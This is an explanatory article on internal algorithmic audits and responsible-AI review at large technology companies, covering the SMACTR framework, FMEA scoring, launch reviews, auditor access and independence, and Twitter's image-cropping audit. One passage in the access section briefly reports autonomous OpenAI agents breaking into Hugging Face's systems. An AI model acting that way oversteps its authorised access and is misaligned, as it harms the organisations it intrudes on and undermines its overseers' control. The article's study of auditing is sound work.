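# Internal algorithmic auditing and responsible-AI review at large technology companies

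## What is an internal algorithmic audit, and how does it differ from a launch review?

An internal algorithmic audit is a structured check, by a company's own employees, of whether an AI system and the way it was built meet declared standards. A launch review is a company's decision process that a product must pass before release. Auditors produce findings, while launch reviewers approve, reject or postpone the release. Audit findings can inform a launch review, but a company may release a product despite adverse findings from a thorough audit, or approve one in a review where nobody looked closely at the model.

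Companies took up this work between 2016 and 2020, partly because outsiders had embarrassed them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit that found commercial face-analysis systems had far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. That year thousands of Google employees also signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and in June the company issued its AI Principles. Such statements multiplied, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 and observes that the industry had no proven way of putting them into practice. Eight of the paper's nine authors, including Gebru, worked at Google. The paper argues that outside audits usually come after a product has harmed someone, and proposes SMACTR, a framework named after its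 five stages, to help employees look for problems earlier.

### What makes a check an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues take their definition of an audit from a software standard by the engineering body IEEE, which calls it "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. To judge conformance, an auditor needs criteria. Measuring how well a model performs is only an evaluation until someone specifies what it should achieve. The independence requirement is harder for a company's own staff to meet.

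Internal algorithmic audits would not qualify as audits in aerospace and similar industries. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list three conditions for certification in those industries: the auditors must come from outside, the process must be systematic and traceable under a recognised standard, and the evidence must be gathered at the level of the fault, so that a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Writers on AI use the word "audit" much more loosely. Of the 58 documents on auditing integrated AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

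Writers also disagree about where "internal" ends. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) separates first-party audits by the developer's own organisation, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by organisations with no contract with the developer. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count anyone with a contract as internal. The simplest test is employment, which makes an audit external if it is done by people outside the company that built the system. A hired consultancy's audit is external by that test, but the consultancy still depends on its client for its fee, so readers learn little from the label "external" unless they know who paid.

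### Six checks on one product

Suppose a company adds a feature to its photo app that groups pictures by the people in them and files the rest under labels such as "beach" or "dog". The company has publicly promised to avoid unfair bias.

In an internal algorithmic audit, employees from outside the product team would read the design documents, trace where the training photos came from, interview the engineers and test whether the feature groups darker faces as accurately as lighter ones. They would then compare the results with the promise and report their findings to the product team and the executives above it.

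External auditors would more likely upload a few thousand labelled photos and count the mistakes. A university group could publish its findings, but a firm that had seen confidential material might not be free to, because developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of such work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

The launch review would cover much more than the model. According to Henderson's *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), any user-visible change at Google needed approvals from people outside the engineering team, who checked legal, privacy, security, reliability and business requirements. An internal tool tracked the approvals, which could differ between products. A privacy reviewer might ask whether users had agreed to face grouping, and a reliability reviewer might ask whether anyone would notice an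 outage. Reviewers would not have to ask about skin colour unless the company had made that a required question. Reviews of AI models work on the same principle. According to *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on a Google image generator, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council looks at evaluations from across a project, makes the release decision and gives it to the product team.

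An impact assessment starts with the people the feature might affect. ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes it as a way to identify, evaluate and document how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society, and recommends repeating it from the design stage until after release. Assessors could begin before there is a model to test. They might ask what a stalker could do with an album of every picture of one person. They would give their written assessment to the designers and to whoever manages the company's risks.

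In red teaming, people attack the system to try to make it fail. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote a 2023 US executive order that called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers may be employees or outsiders. For the photo feature, they would look for pictures that received an insulting label, and would give the developers each picture with its label, a category and a risk rating. These findings would show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users or whether the feature as a whole keeps the company's promise.

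Finally, the corporate internal audit function is easily confused with the internal algorithmic audit because of its name. It is independent of management and reports to the board on whether risk controls work, whereas a research group that audits algorithms may have no reporting line to the board. In the three lines model, a common way to divide risk work, internal audit is the third line, after the teams that own a risk and the teams that advise on and monitor it. Its staff might never test a photo, but they would ask whether the bias test required by company rules took place and whether anyone fixed the problems it found. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes in-house teams, outsourced services and mixtures of the two.

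### Access against independence

Internal auditors can see nearly everything about a system but answer to the company that made it, while external auditors are more independent of the company but often see only the system's outputs.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Grey-box access lies somewhere between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. A black-box auditor of the photo feature could show that it confuses sisters more often when they are dark-skinned. The auditor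 would need the training data to show that the company had collected few dark-skinned faces, and internal documents to show that the team knew.

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, voluntary outside audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Google defended such limits while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

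How much an outside auditor loses depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditor helped most, while access to the model's internals added little. That access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. The classifiers in the fairness task had only five inputs each, so they were far simpler than a photo app. Still, the results suggest that an outsider with plenty of labelled photos could measure bias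 tolerably well, and would need internal access mainly to catch a company that misreports its model's answers. The experiment did not vary access to documents or staff, where employees' advantage is probably greatest.

Outsiders who do get access may have to accept the company's terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

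Employees, by contrast, are less independent. Raji, Smart and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product meets its date, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that managers may press auditors to keep bad findings out of a report. These are mostly arguments from incentives, and they don't show how often such problems occur. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that gatekeepers inside a company can also keep evidence from its own auditors. Even an honest internal audit may earn little public trust because, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), companies rarely share the results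 with outsiders.

### Five questions to ask of any review

To judge how far a review can be relied on, it is useful to ask what standard it applies, what the reviewers can see, whom they report to, whether they can stop a release, and what record they leave. Job titles and committee names are much less informative.

An internal audit may apply a law, a technical norm or the company's own principles. Raji, Smart and colleagues use company principles in the absence of a more universal standard, but acknowledge the criticism that these are vague. Vague principles make it hard to decide what counts as a pass. If the photo feature groups 97% of lighter faces correctly and 93% of darker ones, the principles may not settle whether the company has broken its promise. Safety engineers usually set a level below which they will tolerate a risk. Raji, Smart and colleagues suggest that ethics reviewers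 could develop something similar, but they offer no number, and without one the auditor and the product manager can interpret the same result differently.

What reviewers can see varies within a company, as well as between insiders and outsiders. A launch reviewer who works from a form sees only what the product team chose to write on it. Casper and colleagues note that even a model card, a short document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits, is less informative than full records of training and testing.

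Reviewers who report to the head of a photo app have to ask their own boss to delay its launch. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) address this conflict by having the head of internal audit report directly to the board, which also authorises that person's appointment and removal.

Launch reviewers can stop a release if the product needs their approval and the company enforces that rule. Internal auditors generally cannot. In the framework proposed by Raji, Smart and colleagues, the audit informs a decision that other people make, which may be to abandon the product. Reporting to the board does not give auditors a veto. A head of internal audit who believes that management has accepted too much risk must raise the matter with senior management and then with the board, but the Institute of Internal Auditors says that resolving the risk is not the auditor's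 responsibility. Independence therefore does not guarantee the power to block a launch, and a reviewer who has that power may report to the executive who wants the launch.

Raji, Smart and colleagues want an internal audit to leave a file from which a later reader could reconstruct the key decisions. When management accepts a risk, the Institute of Internal Auditors advises recording the reason, the date and the name of the person who accepted it. Without such a record, nobody can later tell whether a launch's reviewers found no problems or found one and were overruled.

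### Four ways a review fails to bind

A review is binding when an adverse finding makes the company change, delay or drop the product. A review can fail to be binding in four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

An override occurs when a decision-maker receives a reviewer's adverse finding and rejects, softens or ignores it. For example, the auditors report that the photo feature does worse on darker faces, and a vice-president ships it anyway. This isn't necessarily misconduct, since weighing risks is part of a manager's job and the finding may be weak or the harm small. Pressing auditors to suppress or change a finding is different, and the Institute of Internal Auditors lists it among the threats to their independence. An override of a written finding should leave a document, but if someone softened the finding before it was written down, the only evidence may be the reviewer's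 memory.

In a bypass, the company releases a product, or tests it on users, without a review that its own rules required. The product team might switch the photo feature on for 1% of users in one country and call it an experiment. There is no adverse finding to leak because no review took place. To establish a bypass, an outsider has to know both what the rules required and what the company did, and companies seldom publish their rules in that much detail.

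Shortening is harder to spot because the approval tool shows the same tick for a shortened review as for a full one. A shortened review has less time or a narrower scope than the rules required or the reviewers asked for. It might take three days instead of three weeks, or test the labels but not the face grouping. Reviewers may also disagree in good faith about how much testing was enough, so an accusation of shortening needs some evidence of what they had asked for or what was usual.

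The company can also reorganise the reviewers by dissolving the team, cutting its budget, spreading its members across product groups or placing it under an executive responsible for launches. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and the announcement alone doesn't show whether the change will strengthen or weaken the team. The change affects every later product, but it may not appear in any one product's file. For example, the photo feature could pass its review because the person who used to test for skin colour now works elsewhere.

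## How does the audit framework written at Google work, step by step?

SMACTR is a procedure for auditing an AI system while colleagues are still building it. Its five stages are Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. At each stage, the people involved add documents to a file that becomes the basis of the audit report. Raji and colleagues call this a "transparency trail".

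The paper explains the stages through Company X, an invented consultancy that builds AI for clients. Company X has five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, safety, responsibility, and privacy. One invented client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The authors chose this example to show that an audit can find problems even in a product that looks harmless. Another invented client wants a tool for screening possible cases of child abuse, where a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

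### Methods taken from aerospace, medicine and finance

Most of SMACTR's methods come from industries that were auditing dangerous products long before anyone audited AI. Aerospace engineers use checklists so that hurried designers do not forget known hazards. Raji and colleagues adopt the idea but prefer open questions, because people can tick a yes-or-no box without thinking. Aerospace engineers also practise traceability: they link each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it, so that an investigator can trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. FMEA, a method for listing and ranking the ways a design can fail, comes from the same tradition.

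The paper borrows design controls and the design history file from the medical device industry. US law requires device makers to follow design controls, which are documented procedures for showing that a device suits its intended use and that its makers anticipated the risks. The makers keep the evidence in a design history file, where an inspector can find it.

The framework takes the auditor's right of access from finance. Internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to the people, records and information they need, including those of outside contractors. An AI auditor who needs the product manager's permission for each interview can gather much less information.

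Methods borrowed from aerospace and medical-device engineering fit AI imperfectly. Engineers in those fields write down their requirements before they build, whereas AI teams tend to work in short cycles and revise the product as they go, so an auditor may find no record of what the model was supposed to do. Faults are also harder to trace in AI, because a model blends its data sources and a change to one can alter its behaviour everywhere. Raji and colleagues propose that auditors list better record-keeping among the things the team must fix, and help engineers write the missing documents.

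### Who writes what

The auditors do most of the writing, but they depend on the product and engineering teams for much of their evidence.

| Stage | Product and engineering teams supply | Auditors produce or assemble |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements document; statement of the principles that apply | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing design records; interviews | Stakeholder map; map of the development process; interview findings; first FMEA |
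| Artifact Collection | Model cards; datasheets; design documents | Checklist of the required documents |
| Testing | Access to the system | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Mitigation plan, written jointly with the auditors | Final risk analysis; algorithmic design history file; summary report |

### Scoping: what is the system for, and whom could it harm?

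Auditors begin by reading the product team's requirements and confirming which principles the system has to meet. They look for similar products, inside the company or at competitors, and ask what went wrong with them. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage.

In the ethical review, auditors ask whom the system is likely to affect, and how. Developers often don't notice their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want an internal ethics board with varied members, including independent experts in the field and people from marginalised groups. They compare it to the boards that protect human subjects in medical research. They also suggest that reviewers, after giving a first opinion, consider whether they might later have reason to regret it.

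A social impact assessment informs the ethical review. The auditors identify how the system might change people's health, communities, rights or ways of life, and judge how severe each harm would be in the setting where the client plans to use it. The same kind of statistical error can get very different severity ratings depending on whether the wrong prediction is about a smile or about a parent.

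At first, the auditors expect little harm from the photo booth beyond inconvenience and some excluded or dissatisfied customers. The child-abuse tool raises harder questions from the start because the client could build it in many ways and give it more or less influence over caseworkers, and a poor model could contribute to a death or the separation of a family.

### Mapping: who built it, and how could it fail?

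In the second stage, the auditors review the existing work and find out who did it. The stakeholder map records each person's part in the project so that an investigator will later know whom to ask. The auditors also produce a map of the development process and an overview of the engineering, which matters most when several models feed into one product.

The auditors then interview the engineers and others close to the work. The paper calls this an ethnographic field study, after the way anthropologists learn how a group works by spending time with it. Documents alone may not reveal why a team made a choice. One engineer might pick a convenient dataset and another a reasonable model design, but together these choices could produce a system that fails for some users. The interviewer should also ask what the team's measurements leave out.

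Choosing a measurement can be an ethical decision. In the child-abuse case, false positives would overwhelm staff and might separate families that could have recovered, while false negatives might leave a child dead or injured. Lowering the score at which the tool raises an alarm would catch more real cases but also flag more innocent parents. Better code cannot settle that trade-off, and Raji and colleagues want the auditors to make the company state which error it would rather accept.

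The smile detector seems less harmless at this stage because its design may exclude people with autism, people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face, and anyone who wants a serious picture.

### Ranking the failures with FMEA

The auditors start the FMEA during Mapping, use it to decide what to test, and revise it as results come in. The method goes back to a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022).

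Raji and colleagues leave the format open. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual steps. The analysts list what each part of the system should do and the ways it could fail. For each failure they give three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O), and difficulty of detection (D), where 10 means that existing checks are least likely to catch it. They multiply these to get a risk priority number:

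RPN = S × O × D

The number ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest first. The scores below are invented to show how this would work for the photo booth, and do not come from Raji and colleagues.

| Possible failure (all scores invented) | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera often misses the smiles of darker-skinned customers | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Booth owner treats smile records as proof that customers were happy | 6 | 3 | 8 | 144 |
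| Customers' photos leak from storage | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Camera fires when nobody is smiling | 2 | 7 | 2 | 28 |

The team would start with the missed smiles. The leak has the highest severity but ranks third because the imaginary scorer thought it unlikely. If the scorer had rated its likelihood 4 instead of 2, its score would have doubled to 180 and moved it into second place. The ranking is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

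Social harms are seriously difficult to score. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who handled ethical risks in AI at six companies. One research scientist said that you may not know whether the chance of such a harm is 10% or 90%. Others asked whose harm they should be scoring, since a failure that barely affects the company might be severe for a user. Most liked having an ordered procedure, but a product manager said that FMEA and a related method were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, formed after about five minutes of introduction to each method.

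The 2023 paper by Rismani and colleagues gives a better idea of what FMEA can find. They applied it to six filtering steps in preparing the training data for an image generator and listed 22 possible failures, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. One was new to them: a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. The generator might then misinterpret words used by artists from those groups. The lead author needed only 10 to 12 hours for each analysis. However, the researchers worked from interviews and published documents and presented the exercise as an illustration, so it doesn't show that FMEA would have changed a real product.

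FMEA can also miss failures that arise between components or between teams, because analysts take a system apart and examine the pieces. Rismani and colleagues therefore tried a second method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who controls what and how instructions pass between them. With it they found an organisational, not technical, failure in which the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Raji and colleagues also recommend adding ideas from systems theory and broad "what if" questions to the scoring. They acknowledge the criticism that purely risk-based governance failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

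### Artifact Collection: model cards and datasheets

Before testing, the auditors check that the team has produced the artifacts it should have, meaning documents and other products of the work. A missing artifact is itself a finding about how the team works. Sometimes the documents are scattered among several teams, or nobody wrote them. In some cases the auditors can require the product team to write them retrospectively, or the auditors can write them. Having the auditors write them is awkward, because they would be relying on their own account of somebody else's work.

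Model cards and datasheets are the main inputs. A model card describes the finished model, including how the developers built it, what they assumed, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes the data, including how its creators collected it, whether it relates to people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it. The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where a component is sold with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Ideally the product team writes both documents during development, while people still remember the details.

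An auditor uses these documents to decide where to look. The model card for the smile detector suggests a possible misuse, since a client might take a smile as evidence of a good mood. The datasheet describes CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face photos with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Women make up 58.1% of it and men 42%, which seems fairly balanced. Age is less balanced, with 77.8% of the faces aged 45 or under.

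The paper's skin-tone figures are reversed. Raji and colleagues write that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but the table in their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8% lighter and 14.2% darker. In a real audit, an engineer who trusted the datasheet without checking it against its source might look for more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse.

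### Testing: trying to make it fail

The auditors do most of the hands-on work in the fourth stage. They try to trigger the highest-risk failures identified in the FMEA. They also reread the documents and judge how likely the system is to break the company's principles.

In adversarial testing, auditors choose inputs that might produce a bad result. For the photo booth, they could alter a picture in one respect and see whether the detector's output changes. For the child-abuse tool, they would invent profiles of varied families and change details that correlate with race or poverty. If the risk score rises when only such a detail changes, the model may have learned a biased association. They should also test combinations, because a system might work acceptably for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall but badly for darker-skinned women.

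The auditors enter the results in an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk high, medium or low from its likelihood and severity. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred during adversarial testing. The likelihood estimate is a weak point in the method, because an auditor would also need a representative sample to estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter the failure.

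In the paper's example, the chart shows that both products threaten the privacy principle, because one uses data about children and the other uses faces, which can identify people. The smile detector also threatens the principle of justice and fairness, because it performs worse for some underrepresented groups. The client is imaginary, so these results are illustrative rather than measured.

### Reflection: two products, two outcomes

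In the last stage the auditors compare the test results with the principles they confirmed at the start, and identify which principles the product would put at risk. They also consider how people will actually use the product, which may differ from the designers' idealised picture of it. For example, the designers of the child-abuse tool might intend its score as one piece of information among many, while a busy caseworker might treat it as the final decision.

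For the photo booth, the auditors and engineers can agree on a list of repairs:

- retrain the model on more varied faces, with extra examples from the groups that CelebA underrepresents
- treat a smile as a pose for a photo, and not as a sign of how someone feels
- leave the automatic trigger off until the customer gives permission on the screen
- tell customers how the booth stores and protects their pictures

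Only one of the four involves the model. With these conditions met, Company X could approve the product with some confidence.

The child-abuse tool has no such list. Raji and colleagues say the company might pause or cancel the project while it looks further into the ethics of the use. It would also have to ask whether its team can carry out the safeguards needed in such a risky setting. Even with a more accurate model, the company could still decide that it should not supply a tool for this purpose at all.

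The auditors and engineers record the agreed fixes in a mitigation plan, which should reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The algorithmic design history file contains or refers to all the documents produced during the process, and should show why the company thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The audit team writes a shorter summary report from this file and compares the findings with the original ethical objectives and engineering requirements.

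The authors published a worked example of the photo-booth audit, with templates that other companies can fill in. It leaves out the experimental results, interview transcripts, design history file and summary report. Readers can therefore see what the forms look like, but not how an auditor would reason from mixed results to a recommendation.

### What the framework leaves undecided

SMACTR begins after someone has decided that a system needs an audit. Raji and colleagues treat the choice of systems as a separate research topic, and note that companies in other industries use their discretion, based on the case and how many auditors they have. A company could therefore follow all five stages for some products and never audit its most dangerous one. Raji and colleagues also allow a lighter version of the process but don't say when it is good enough.

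The framework also suits products with one clear use better than products with many. An auditor can scope a smile detector because its purpose is clear. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues doubted that FMEA would work for language models and image generators, which have no single use. These are now among the most important products large technology companies release. An auditor could study a few uses, or examine the steps around the model, as the 2023 study did with data filtering, but either approach would leave much of what users do with the product unexamined.

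The framework also has no threshold for acceptable performance, though auditors could borrow one. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) used a different method to conduct an external audit of a hiring system at Barcelona's public employment agency, and took a benchmark from 1978 US guidelines. Under that benchmark, a selection rate less than 0.80 times that of the most successful group is a sign of adverse impact. For women seeking mid-salary jobs, the ratio was 0.786.

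Using such a number still requires judgement. Galdón-Clavell calls 0.80 a benchmark, not a legal determination, and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent figure. A ratio of 0.786 is hardly worse for the women concerned than 0.80. A hiring benchmark also doesn't help with the child-abuse tool, where the company has to weigh missed cases against false accusations.

The auditors cannot stop a release, so they depend on the goodwill of the product team and the company's leaders. Raji and colleagues write that a thorough process will "hopefully engage the trust of audit targets" and so persuade them to act. That may work when the repair is easy, as with the booth's permission screen, but it is unreliable when the recommendation is to cancel a contract.

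Raji and colleagues do not claim that the framework makes an internal audit sufficient. They concede that auditors share their employer's interests, but answer that internal audits have helped control risk in finance, aviation, food, chemicals and pharmaceuticals as one part of "a broader system of required quality checks and balances". The word "required" matters because in several of those industries a regulator can demand the audit file or keep a product off the market, whereas a company that adopts SMACTR voluntarily has only its own leaders to satisfy.

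*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside audit, shows how the two kinds of check could fit together. It examines the social network's recommendation system from a partial copy of its code and lists the points where the analysis stopped because the auditors could not consult engineers or see undisclosed settings. The paper says that SMACTR's Mapping and Artifact Collection stages assume the cooperative access the auditors lacked, and it therefore presents its method as a complement to SMACTR.

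### Has anyone used it?

Neither Google nor anyone else appears to have published a completed SMACTR audit of a live product. Raji and colleagues describe their procedure as "validated", but both cases they use to demonstrate it are hypothetical. In January 2020, the week they presented the paper, VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap* reported that Google Cloud was using model cards for some of its models. This is evidence that Google had adopted one of the framework's documents, but not that it had adopted the five-stage audit. Google also reviews products against its AI Principles, through a separate operational process.

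*Can AI be Auditable?* notes that most AI audits are internal, so unpublished audits may exist. But without a published case, outsiders can't tell how long a SMACTR audit takes, how often it finds something serious, or whether product teams act on the findings.

The closest published example comes from medicine. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a model that some of them had developed to detect hip fractures in X-rays. They used a modified version of SMACTR, with scoping, mapping, an FMEA and separate tests for different kinds of patient and fracture. A radiologist also reviewed every error the model made on a set of 400 X-rays, looking for patterns.

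Researchers often score such models by the chance that they rate a random fracture as more suspicious than a random healthy hip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The model scored 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists, and 0.980 on X-rays from a second hospital, in California. The fuller evaluation found two obstacles to safe use that these scores did not reveal. The cut-off chosen in Adelaide, above which the model reports a fracture, performed quite differently on the Californian images. The model also made more mistakes on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease.

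This is good evidence that a SMACTR-style audit can find faults that ordinary testing misses. It is weaker evidence about audits at large technology companies, where a product manager may have a launch date to meet. The model in this study was not yet in clinical use, the study had no funder, and the researchers were free to publish their own product's weaknesses.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner also co-wrote *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a general guide to such audits in medicine. It assigns separate tasks to developers, who can change a model, and to users, who can only change how they work with it. Liu and colleagues value FMEA for starting a critical discussion, but warn that it cannot establish whether a system is acceptable or guarantee that the team has thought of every risk. They add that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, so two careful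 teams might rank the same failures differently.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Two of the framework's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left Google within 14 months of its publication, and both departures were bitterly disputed. They had led the company's Ethical AI team together. Gebru had also been lead author on the datasheets proposal, and Mitchell on the model cards proposal.

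Gebru's dispute began with a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said managers told her to withdraw it or remove its Google authors' names, without properly explaining who had objected or why. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks. He also said it left out relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the reviewers' identities and exact comments, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had fired her. Dean said the company had accepted her resignation, and Gebru replied that she had not resigned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised to staff that her departure had led some of them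 to question their place at the company, and promised to review what had happened.

Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported, citing an unnamed source, that Mitchell was using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

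Gebru's dispute was about who may approve a researcher's publication, and Mitchell's was about her conduct as an employee. Neither concerned a SMACTR audit or a product launch, so they are not examples of a company overriding an audit finding. Whichever account is right, both disputes show how much power an employer has over the people who examine its technology. SMACTR has no rules to protect an auditor's job, although it has detailed rules for the documents that auditors should keep.

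## What other frameworks have company researchers proposed, and what happened when they were used?

In May 2021 Twitter published a detailed internal audit of a product in use. Nobody has published such an audit using SMACTR. Twitter's researchers organised the work around users' complaints instead of a general procedure. Staff at Facebook and LinkedIn wrote broader frameworks, but only LinkedIn reported what happened when it applied one to a named product.

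### Twitter's audit of its photo cropping

From 2018 Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop photos in people's timelines. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the company trained the model on eye-tracking data, which record where people look. The model scored each region of a photo for saliency, or how likely it was to catch the eye, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020 users posted pictures in which the crop kept a lighter-skinned face and cut out a darker-skinned one. Others complained about crops centred on women's bodies.

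In its 2020 post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter said it had already run 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups and that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. It also admitted that it should have anticipated the possible harm when it designed the product. But even if a model picks each group equally often, chance can easily move the result of 200 trials by seven percentage points in either direction. Most of the gaps Twitter later published were no bigger than that, so the earlier test could have missed them.

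Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, examined whether Twitter's image-cropping model systematically favoured people by race or gender, and what might cause this. They also asked which harms a quantitative analysis would miss and what could replace the model. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to META, Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Mishra came from a research group that improved the company's models for analysing tweets, so the auditors were not entirely separate from the people who built such systems.

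They chose a fairness measure called demographic parity. If a picture shows one person from group *a* and one from group *b*, the crop should favour each about equally often. The model has a disparate impact on group *a* if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here R = 1 means the highest-scoring point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the amount of inequality the auditor will tolerate. Perfect parity gives a ratio of 1.

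The photos came from WikiCeleb, a collection of 4,073 celebrity pictures. The researchers built it from Wikidata, a public database that also supplied the gender and ethnicity labels. After dropping small groups, they had 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups, they drew a random photo from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. The ratios below are calculated from the published shares.

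| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |

Yee and colleagues give no value for ε, which determines whether the model passes. Under the 0.80 benchmark from US hiring guidelines, the model would fail on gender. It would pass on race overall, but that overall figure hides a failure for white and Black women.

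The researchers then scored each photo separately instead of in a combined picture. The gender gap remained, but the racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men, so something about the combined picture was affecting the racial result. One possible cause, which Yee and colleagues call speculative, is that lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photos. They did not check whether the eye-tracking data were biased.

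The researchers found little support for the complaint that crops focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of women and 100 of men, no more than three per group were centred away from the head, usually on something like the number on a sports shirt.

The software also amplified small differences in score by always choosing the highest-scoring point. If two faces scored almost the same, it chose the higher-scoring one every time someone posted that picture. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the maximum. Choosing the point at random, in proportion to the scores, would reduce the effect but make crops unpredictable.

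### Why equal numbers would not have been enough

Yee and colleagues argued that the model would have been a bad idea even with perfect parity. Cropping out one of two people means something different if the picture shows software engineers than if it shows criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two. A crop on a woman's shirt number may look like a crop on her chest, because viewers do not know why the software cropped there. The researchers also rejected the assumption that every photo has one best crop and that a company can predict it from other people's eye movements. They recommended giving the choice back to the person posting the photo, ideally by showing the whole picture.

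Twitter did roughly that. It tested uncropped photos with a small group of users in March 2021, and in May it began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped to everyone. It also added a preview so people could see how a photo would look before posting it. Twitter concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people".

The audit's contribution is harder to judge. Public complaints had already led Twitter to promise in October 2020 that it would rely less on the algorithm, before the researchers collected WikiCeleb that November and began the main experiment. The audit gave Twitter better evidence and a fuller argument for removing the model, but it does not show that an internal team could have got the model removed without the complaints.

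Yee and colleagues had tested only for race and gender, but because Twitter also released its code, outsiders could look for problems the auditors had not considered. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested the algorithm on pictures of cheap and expensive things and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it cut the META team in layoffs that removed about half the company's workforce. Musk said Twitter had no choice because it was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs ended the team's work on later products, but cuts that broad are not evidence that Twitter was punishing the team for its findings.

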